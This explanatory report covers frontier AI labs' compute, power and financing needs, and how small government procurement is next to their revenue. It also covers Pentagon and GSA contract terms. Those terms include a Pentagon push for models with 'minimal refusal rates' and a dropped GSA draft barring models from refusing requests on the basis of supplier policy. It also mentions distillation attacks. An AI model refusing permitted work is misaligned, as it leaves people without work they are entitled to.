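# Government procurement, electricity and nuclear power as influences on which AI companies scale fastest

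## What does an AI company need in order to grow?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The main ones in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of the rocket company SpaceX). A lab needs researchers and data, but most of all it needs compute, the amount of calculation it can carry out, which is measured in single operations or numbers of specialised chips. The chips cost tens of billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city. A lab can therefore grow only as fast as it finds paying customers, lenders and sites with enough power, and governments influence some of these.

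### Training, experiments and inference

A training run is the single long computation that produces a finished model, in which chips extract patterns from a vast body of data. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier run took around 100 septillion operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, the run would take about 400 million years.

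Most research computing happens before the final training run starts. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed enough in their stock-market filings for the same calculation, and their final runs took about 23% and 12% of the spending, respectively. Three companies are a small sample, and the shares measure money rather than computing operations, but at all three the final runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending.

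Inference is the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Ostrovsky puts the electricity used by a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot at 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. But ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users, and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more electricity per request. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the money, chips and power behind AI, and it produces much of the public evidence on them.

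All three activities run on much the same chips, so a lab that is short of compute has to choose between serving customers for revenue now and doing research for a better model later. Some capacity is less flexible, because cloud companies use it to run certain models for their own customers, and the lab may be unable to move those machines to research. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). A company has some interest in telling investors that it could sell more than it can make, but Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for short-term capacity suggests that the shortage is real.

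### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it has used. A megawatt is a million watts of power, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A machine that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt day and night uses 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. An average American household uses about 0.029 megawatt-hours a day, so the data centre uses as much electricity as a little over 800,000 homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a round figure of a million homes.

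A company that announces "a gigawatt" of capacity may mean IT power or facility power. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, including the AI chips, the ordinary processors and storage in the same servers, and the network switches between servers. The AI chips account for only about 40% of a site's power, by the estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI finds that it is typically about 1.3 times IT power. A campus with 1,000 megawatts of IT equipment may thus need a 1,300-megawatt supply. Specialists sometimes have to guess which figure a company means. OpenAI gave its total capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts a 90% chance on this meaning IT power.

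Data centres also need firm power, meaning electricity they can count on at all hours. Training uses a lot of power without a break, and customers send requests at night too, but the stronger reason is the price of the equipment. Epoch AI has modelled a typical American site with one gigawatt of IT equipment and put its full cost at $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. If electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour and the machines run at 71% of capacity on average, as the model assumes, the electricity comes to roughly $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Nearly all of the rest, about $22 million a day, is owed whether or not the machines are running. An operator will therefore pay a good deal extra for power that never stops, and even more to have it a year sooner.

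Solar panels alone cannot power a data centre around the clock, and today's batteries only partly help because they run down after a few hours. Natural gas plants can run all day and are fairly quick to build. Most sites also keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails. The plans for one Anthropic data centre include 238 of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

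### What a gigawatt costs

According to Epoch AI's data hub, the typical capital cost of an AI data centre in late 2025 was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was for IT hardware and $14 billion for the building, cooling and electrical plant, labour and land. The total cost per gigawatt of facility power was lower, about $30 billion, because a gigawatt of facility power supports only about two thirds of a gigawatt of servers. Switches and other IT equipment add about 14% to the servers' power use, and cooling and losses add roughly another 30% to that total.

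Individual projects roughly fit the lower figure. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should need about 3.3 gigawatts for the whole site when complete, and Epoch AI expects it to cost more than $100 billion, or upwards of roughly $30 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has given investors a higher figure of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, while the brokerage Bernstein estimated around $35 billion, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein attributed the difference to Nvidia having future, more expensive generations of chips in mind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also used a figure of up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

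Whichever number is right, most of the cost is hardware that ages quickly. In Epoch AI's model, the one-gigawatt site's yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. That range of about $6 billion is several times the site's yearly electricity bill.

### From revenue to compute and back

An AI company uses money from customers and investors to pay for chips and buildings, and the buildings need a connection to a power supply. Once connected, the chips train and run models, customers pay for those models, and the cycle repeats on a larger scale. A company can stall at any of these steps.

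Anthropic is a rapid example of this cycle. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a company filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. About $5 billion of that went on capacity under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and this was the main reason the company returned to an operating loss. A lab that underestimates its own growth has to buy the extra capacity it needs at these higher short-term prices.

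AI companies raise most of the money for new capacity before they earn revenue from it. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of loans that investors then made to finance computing capacity for Anthropic. To supply the chips, a specially created company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI processors and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, and the chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the debt Broadcom backs carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the unbacked debt, which is also last in line for repayment.

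Data center buildings follow a similar pattern. Project companies at five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion to build space for 1.43 gigawatts of IT equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the space and provide it to Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of the rent. When an established supplier backs a young customer's credit in this way, a lab can order far more than it could buy with its own cash.

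Besides credit, a working site needs land with a large power connection, permits and finished interconnection work, all of which the developers brought to these deals. Interconnection work is the studies, approvals and construction required before a large user can join the grid. The large American sites in Epoch AI's hub took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt, so a lab has to order capacity for customers it does not have yet.

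Growth is a gamble because a company that buys too little compute cannot serve its customers, but "if you buy too much compute, you go out of business," as Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said on a podcast (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*). By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with half of it due before December 2030. OpenAI's position looks tighter. It has about $750 billion of compute on order through the end of the decade, some fifteen times its annualised revenue, and that revenue barely grew between September and November 2026. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the German article *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*.

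### Who owns and who rents

AI labs get their compute in very different ways. Epoch AI estimates, in "H100 equivalents", how much computing capacity each lab uses. One H100 equivalent is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard a few years ago.

| Lab | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents, with 90% range) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rents, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
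| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rents, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta's own fleet, plus a little rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX's own fleet |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how much of its compute goes to its frontier lab. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, where Anthropic is one of the customers, and Meta needs a large share of its own to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. A company can therefore own the most chips without using the most for frontier models. OpenAI owns almost none, but at the end of 2025 it may have been using slightly more compute for frontier models than any other company.

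Amazon, Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that own data centres and rent out computing, including to AI labs. Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and the three companies' cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). All three also sell models that compete with Anthropic's.

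During 2026, AI companies changed how much of their computing capacity they own and how much they rent. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of AI chips installed by the end of June, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to its accounts (Heffernan, *SpaceX*, 2026), and it now rents much of this capacity to rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI, which already rented capacity, leased a 10-gigawatt campus in August from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). Anthropic is moving somewhat toward ownership, with dedicated infrastructure of its own called Anthropic Direct.

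When a lab rents computing capacity, the provider usually has to secure the grid connection, so an electricity shortage affects the lab through higher prices or late delivery. The lab can also spread its orders across several providers and regions. But it depends on their timetables, and a provider with its own AI lab may eventually want the machines back.

### Where government enters

Governments affect this cycle both as customers and as regulators of electricity. Their purchases (procurement) add to a lab's revenue, but governments can also shut a supplier out, as the Trump administration tried to do in February 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Public authorities also issue the permits for power plants and set many of the rules on who may connect to the grid, when, and at whose expense. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional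 grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for data centres and other large users (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

Government purchasing and access to electricity both matter to the AI industry, but it is harder to establish how much they change which companies grow fastest. They change the ranking only if they help or hurt one company more than its rivals. If every lab waited equally long for grid connections, for example, AI as a whole would slow but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking also depends on how growth is measured, so the effects of purchasing and electricity have to be assessed for each measure. OpenAI probably used the most compute at the end of 2025, while Anthropic's revenue was growing fastest, at about tenfold a year, and SpaceX more than tripled its installed capacity in the twelve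 months to June 2026.

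## How much do governments buy from frontier AI companies?

Frontier labs sell far less to governments than to other customers. Anthropic told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. News coverage can make government sales seem larger, because headlines usually give a contract's maximum value.

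### The Pentagon's $200 million awards

The contract ceiling is the most that an agency may pay under a contract. An obligation is money the agency has legally committed so far, and recognised revenue is what the supplier enters in its accounts after doing the work. A supplier can hold a contract with a ceiling of billions of dollars and earn nothing from it. When the weapons maker Anduril signed a $20 billion agreement with the US Army in March 2026, its president, Matthew Steckman, said, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle" (quoted in Observer (2026)).

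In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier labs agreements with ceilings of $200 million each, OpenAI in June and Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each company was to build prototypes of AI tools for both combat and office work. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each July award at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 obligated. It names one recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be xAI's contracting company, since CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, named xAI among the four winners. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI also started with just under $2 million. The Pentagon therefore initially committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million, or 1%.

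HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a federal contract tracker's entry for OpenAI's award, shows obligations still at $2.0 million on 31 March 2026, more than nine months after the agreement began. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar. The entries for Anthropic and Google, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590013*, also show $2.0 million each, but they date from August 2025, a month after the awards, so they are weaker evidence of what happened next.

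The Pentagon may have added money since, or paid for more work under other agreements. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Later versions of the contracts list extra deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions. An amendment to OpenAI's contract from 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military units. Agencies also buy separately. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and obligated the full amount, according to HigherGov. That is more than had been obligated under the better-known contract.

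A high ceiling costs the Pentagon nothing and saves it from negotiating again if it later wants to buy more. The four labs also have to compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, so they probably won't all reach their ceilings. Alongside access to the models, much of what the original contracts covered was briefings, seminars and simulated exercises, which are fairly cheap to provide.

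Budgets are another obstacle to government purchases. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that military commands mostly buy AI software from their operations and maintenance accounts, where it competes for money with training and repairs. The war with Iran drained those accounts in 2026. In June the White House asked Congress for $67.1 billion in emergency defence money, none of it set aside for AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software to the military and would gain from a dedicated budget, but the constraint would apply to frontier AI companies too.

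### What the $90 billion estimate measures

The most widely used count of federal AI contracts comes from three academics who publish with the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. For Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), they searched a commercial database, Leadership Connect, for new contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026), in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, summarise the results:

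| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 961 | 1,743 |
| Money obligated | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

A follow-up article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), gives 2024 obligations as $355 million. That looks like an error, since only $675 million fits the 966% rise that both articles report.

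The Pentagon accounts for 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of their potential value. The follow-up lists $197 million for the Department of Commerce, $138 million for Health and Human Services and $45 million for NASA. By this count, 413 of the 441 federal agencies have no AI contract.

The consultancy McKinsey has also put the potential value of federal AI contracts at "$90 billion or more", according to The Tribune's *McKinsey flags looming AI spending surge for US agencies*. This is probably the Brookings total rounded, since the two figures are so close, and it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The figure is reasonable as a sum of contract ceilings but a poor guide to spending, because agencies had obligated only about eight cents for every dollar of potential value.

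Even the obligated money goes mostly to organisations other than frontier AI companies. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the vendors that dominate total contract value. Palantir sells software that brings an organisation's data together, MITRE is a non-profit research organisation, and the other three are mainly integrators, contractors that assemble and run systems for agencies. ExecutiveGov puts the ten largest "defence AI" awards of fiscal 2025 at $38.3 billion. Its list includes a $10 billion Army agreement with Palantir, a general purchasing agreement for cybersecurity, and a Booz Allen task order on countering weapons of mass destruction.

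Contracts like these pay for years of staff time, data work, equipment and maintenance. A language model may be just one component, which the contractor rents according to use, and some of the "AI" isn't a language model at all. But a keyword search counts the full value of any contract whose description mentions AI. The four labs' ceilings total $800 million, less than 1% of the $91.8 billion, and their initial obligations total $8 million, about 0.1% of the $7.2 billion.

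The same method also misses purchases. *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), from GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how agencies sometimes acquire AI because a supplier introduces it, without seeking a new contract. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* found $5.6 billion of obligations over three years, or nearly $1.9 billion a year, compared with the Brookings figure of $675 million for 2024. The totals are therefore rough. Still, agencies bought $810 billion of goods and services of every kind in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026), so $7.2 billion for AI is less than 1% of federal purchasing even if agencies committed it all in one year.

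### AI tools for a dollar or less

While the Pentagon was signing its prototype agreements, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates shared contracts for the whole federal government, was arranging much cheaper access to software for ordinary office staff. Its OneGov programme sets standard prices and terms so that agencies don't each negotiate their own. Google offered 71% off its office software in April 2025, and other companies followed with AI tools at nominal prices. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made arrangements before xAI joined in September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*.

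Some of these offers cost an agency $1. xAI charged 42 cents per organisation for its Grok models (GSA, 2025). If all 441 federal agencies had signed up at that price, xAI would have earned about $185.

The companies were giving up revenue for a chance at later sales. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition. A trial also helps the seller because staff learn the product and build it into their work, and the agency already knows one of the bidders if it later holds a competition. By September 2026, more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT under such agreements, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

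GSA says its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion and widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, a saving of about $400 per employee. The labs probably gave up much less than $1.4 billion in revenue, because many agencies would have bought fewer licences, or none, at the normal price.

The introductory offers expire during 2026 and 2027, and OpenAI's new agreement is the first to follow them. It runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026. OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and charges half price for usage, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes and generates). Agencies make no minimum commitment. The offer also covers state, local and tribal governments, which brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million people.

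The waived fee would come to $180 million a year for a million users. OpenAI is evidently betting that usage will be worth more than licences. McKinsey's figures give this some support. They show that AI agents routinely use five to 30 times as many tokens as a simple chatbot query, and that agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, about 69% more than a year earlier. The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen roughly tenfold a year, but companies' bills have still risen because usage has grown faster.

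McKinsey warns that agencies that budgeted on trial prices could run short of money. It advises them to set spending limits and use the cheapest model that can do each task well enough. An agency that follows this advice may spend less than the labs hope, and without a minimum commitment it can also leave. GSA has invited other AI companies to make similar offers.

Government spending on AI models could eventually matter to the labs if government use grows sharply. The federal government spends about $140 billion a year on technology, according to Fortune (2026). If a tenth of that went directly to AI models, the labs would share $14 billion a year, equal to about a fifth of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The spending in contract records is still far below that amount.

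### Government money beside company revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. A detailed review of the company's prospectus on the blog thezvi puts revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at about $35 billion. If the Pentagon had spent its full $200 million on Anthropic evenly over the two-year term that Anthropic gave when it announced the award, the contract would have brought in $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter.

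| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Income from a fully spent contract | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $100 million | 2.2% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $50 million | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $25 million | 0.15% |

The 2025 row overstates the contract's contribution, because the agreement began only in July. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million about every 26 hours. It was taking in $2 million, the amount the Pentagon committed at the start, about every 16 minutes. The direct loss of this contract could hardly have slowed the company's growth after the Trump administration moved to exclude it in February 2026.

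OpenAI's position is similar: a fully spent award would add about 0.2% to its annualised revenue of around $50 billion.

Palantir, a large government supplier, reported $809 million of US government revenue for the three months to June 2026, up 90% from a year earlier. That is slightly more than the four labs' ceilings combined, and it is for work already done. In 2025, governments provided $2.4 billion, or 53.7%, of Palantir's revenue, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, by the market-research firm TBR.

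Palantir's Army agreement, signed in July 2025, combines 75 earlier contracts and caps spending at $10 billion over up to ten years. The Army stresses that it has not committed to spending that much, but it has placed orders. On 31 August 2026 it ordered $192 million of work on a targeting system, with $127 million for Palantir and $65 million for Anduril. In September it awarded Palantir another $48.1 million to replace nine old systems for managing ammunition. Palantir had years of experience with government work and products built for particular military tasks, while the labs mostly sell general models that someone else has to fit into an agency's systems.

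xAI is a partial exception among the labs because of its owner. SpaceX sells launches and satellite services to the US government, and it told its own investors that strong relationships with agencies are critical to its business. Government money can therefore help to pay for xAI's growth even if agencies buy very little of Grok.

In Britain, NHS England awarded a Palantir-led group a contract for a health data platform in November 2023. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, or about £47 million a year on average. Although this was a prominent national technology purchase, a lab the size of Anthropic earns more than that yearly average in a day.

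### Sales through cloud companies and contractors

Direct contracts understate what governments spend on AI models, because agencies also get them through other suppliers. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude reached the military's classified systems through a partnership with Palantir. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, which is approved for work at the highest security classification. In these cases, the public contract record may name only the cloud company or the integrator, and the lab's share of the payment stays private.

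Cloud partners brought in 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic's figure of less than 1% for government contracts includes agencies that buy through these partners. If it doesn't, and governments accounted for 5% of the cloud sales, their true share of Anthropic's sales would be up to 2.4 percentage points higher.

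The hidden sales are unlikely to be much larger than this. To provide even 5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, governments would have had to spend $840 million on Claude, more than Palantir earned from the whole US government in the second quarter.

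## How can a government customer affect a company beyond the money it pays?

Government sales are too small to decide which AI company grows fastest, so any large effect governments have as customers must come from something else. A contract can give a lab access to networks that outsiders can't enter, and it can come with conditions on how the product behaves. A contract or a ban may also change what private customers and investors think of the supplier. In the 1960s, American military and space agencies bought nearly all the early integrated circuits, which helped the young industry in several of these ways, but they have much less weight in AI.

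### Getting onto classified networks

The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems into Impact Levels by how sensitive their information is. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7 covers more sensitive material. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries Reuters reporting, describes the two as the secret and top-secret networks. These networks are cut off from the public internet, so an analyst can't open an ordinary online chatbot on them. The supplier has to install its model inside the network, and the government has to approve the installation.

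Newer AI suppliers told Reuters that approval now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, and that the military sped up after it fell out with Anthropic in early 2026. These are the suppliers' own figures, and a company that the Pentagon was eager to bring in may have waited less than most. A lab can release several generations of models in 18 months, so under the old timeline military users would have received a model that civilian customers had already abandoned.

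A slow process also protects whoever has already got through it, so being first is worth much less if rivals need only three months to follow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has called it a mistake that the department was "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude. Moving the work to other models has been quicker than one might expect. In September 2026 Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), even though Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up tools they considered better.

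Companies that work with the military may gain knowledge as well as access. The Intercept found that all four of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements provide for information to flow in both directions, so a lab can learn what military users need before it competes for larger orders. The government also offers help with security. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump's June memorandum, directs agencies to share threat intelligence with AI companies, help them vet staff and strengthen security at data centres. It also covers defence against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on a better one's answers. But this help is available to any willing company, so it gives contract holders little advantage over other labs.

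### "All lawful purposes"

AI companies normally sell their models under a usage policy that prohibits certain uses. They also train the models to refuse certain requests. A military customer can therefore be restricted by the contract, the model or both.

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to remove suppliers' contractual limits on how the department uses AI. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Under an "any lawful use" term, the supplier can't add limits beyond those in the law and the government's own rules. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on mass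 surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the resulting dispute led to its exclusion.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Commanders can't plan an operation around software if its supplier might object halfway through, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But the law changes slowly and is often unclear about new technology, and a supplier may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable for a task. The phrase "all lawful purposes" leaves open what is lawful, but a supplier who disagrees with the government's reading has no contractual right to act on that view.

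Trump's June memorandum extended this approach to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. They must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies must also end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that show a repeated pattern of acting against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant exceptions for up to a year. Breaking Defense interpreted this as targeting any company that tries to restrict government use, with a waiver available for Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities and was already in use at the National Security Agency. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower because it requires repeated conduct, but a company that insists on its own limits in every negotiation could plausibly meet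 that test.

The ban on changing a model without approval could be awkward for AI companies, because they often update commercial models, sometimes to fix a security flaw, and retire old models to free chips for new ones. A government customer that has to approve each change may need its own frozen version, which the company would have to keep running on separate machines.

The Pentagon has also tried to limit refusals by the models themselves. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated OpenAI contract, obtained through The Intercept's lawsuit, that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final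 contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. We can safely conclude that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but whether OpenAI ever agreed is still in dispute.

To meet a request like this, a lab has to use some research time and computing to train and test a special version. But a customer that provides a fraction of a percent of revenue normally has little power to make a company redesign its product, and a lab can turn the work down. If the Pentagon has real leverage over the labs, that leverage comes mostly from what the Pentagon can do to their other business.

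### Buying rules outside the military

Civilian agencies buy AI under separate rules, which have instead moved toward what suppliers wanted. The White House budget office issued two memoranda in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) covers purchasing, and directs agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor and to favour AI made in the United States. Suppliers may not train publicly available models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. The purchasing rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, but not to national security systems.

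In July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and to avoid favouring "ideological dogmas". The budget office turned this into contract requirements in December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must at least ask a vendor for its usage policy, a technical summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask how the company trained the model, which outputs its filters block and whether it changed anything to comply with foreign regulation. They should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a vendor breaks the rules and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract.

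Most of this is paperwork that a large lab already has. Hickok (2026) criticises the December memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where they can, and the Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that officials may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers get 15 business days to answer a written notice of an apparent violation. Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials may apply such broad language unevenly, which could deter smaller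 suppliers. That seems plausible, since OpenAI or Google can spread the cost of a compliance team over far more sales than a start-up can.

GSA, the agency behind the government's shared contracts, went through three versions of a standard clause in 2026. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came close to the Pentagon's position. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" purpose and barred an AI system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies, as Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains. Industry objected strongly. GSA dropped both demands in June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The other main terms changed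 as follows:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whenever a contractor supplies or uses AI in a GSA contract | When a language model processes government data, with some exceptions | When the government is buying a system with a language model as a material feature |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure unbiased AI | Contractor must ensure unbiased AI | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
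| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Use American models as much as possible | Use American models as much as possible |

The final clause took effect on 19 October, but MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says that formal rulemaking will follow, so the text may change again. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls the neutrality standard "substantially relaxed". The government can still run automated tests for bias and other faults and suspend use of a model at any time, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

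GSA's retreat suggests that AI companies have some bargaining power with the government. They already sell these models to businesses on standard terms, and they can put other customers first if federal terms are much worse. The agency also wants the same models that everyone else is using.

### Why the Pentagon wants several suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later that day, Breaking Defense reported. The Department of War's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly supply chips or cloud computing. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google train leading models, and Reflection is a start-up that hopes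 to. The Pentagon did not immediately respond when Military Times asked about the financial terms.

The department said it wanted to prevent "vendor lock", in which a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that it can't easily leave. The conflict with Anthropic made that risk obvious, but Michael also argued that relying on even a cooperative supplier could leave the military with an inferior model, because the lead in AI changes hands often. Trump's memorandum likewise tells agencies to bring in advanced models quickly from several vendors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a hedge against any one company becoming a choke point.

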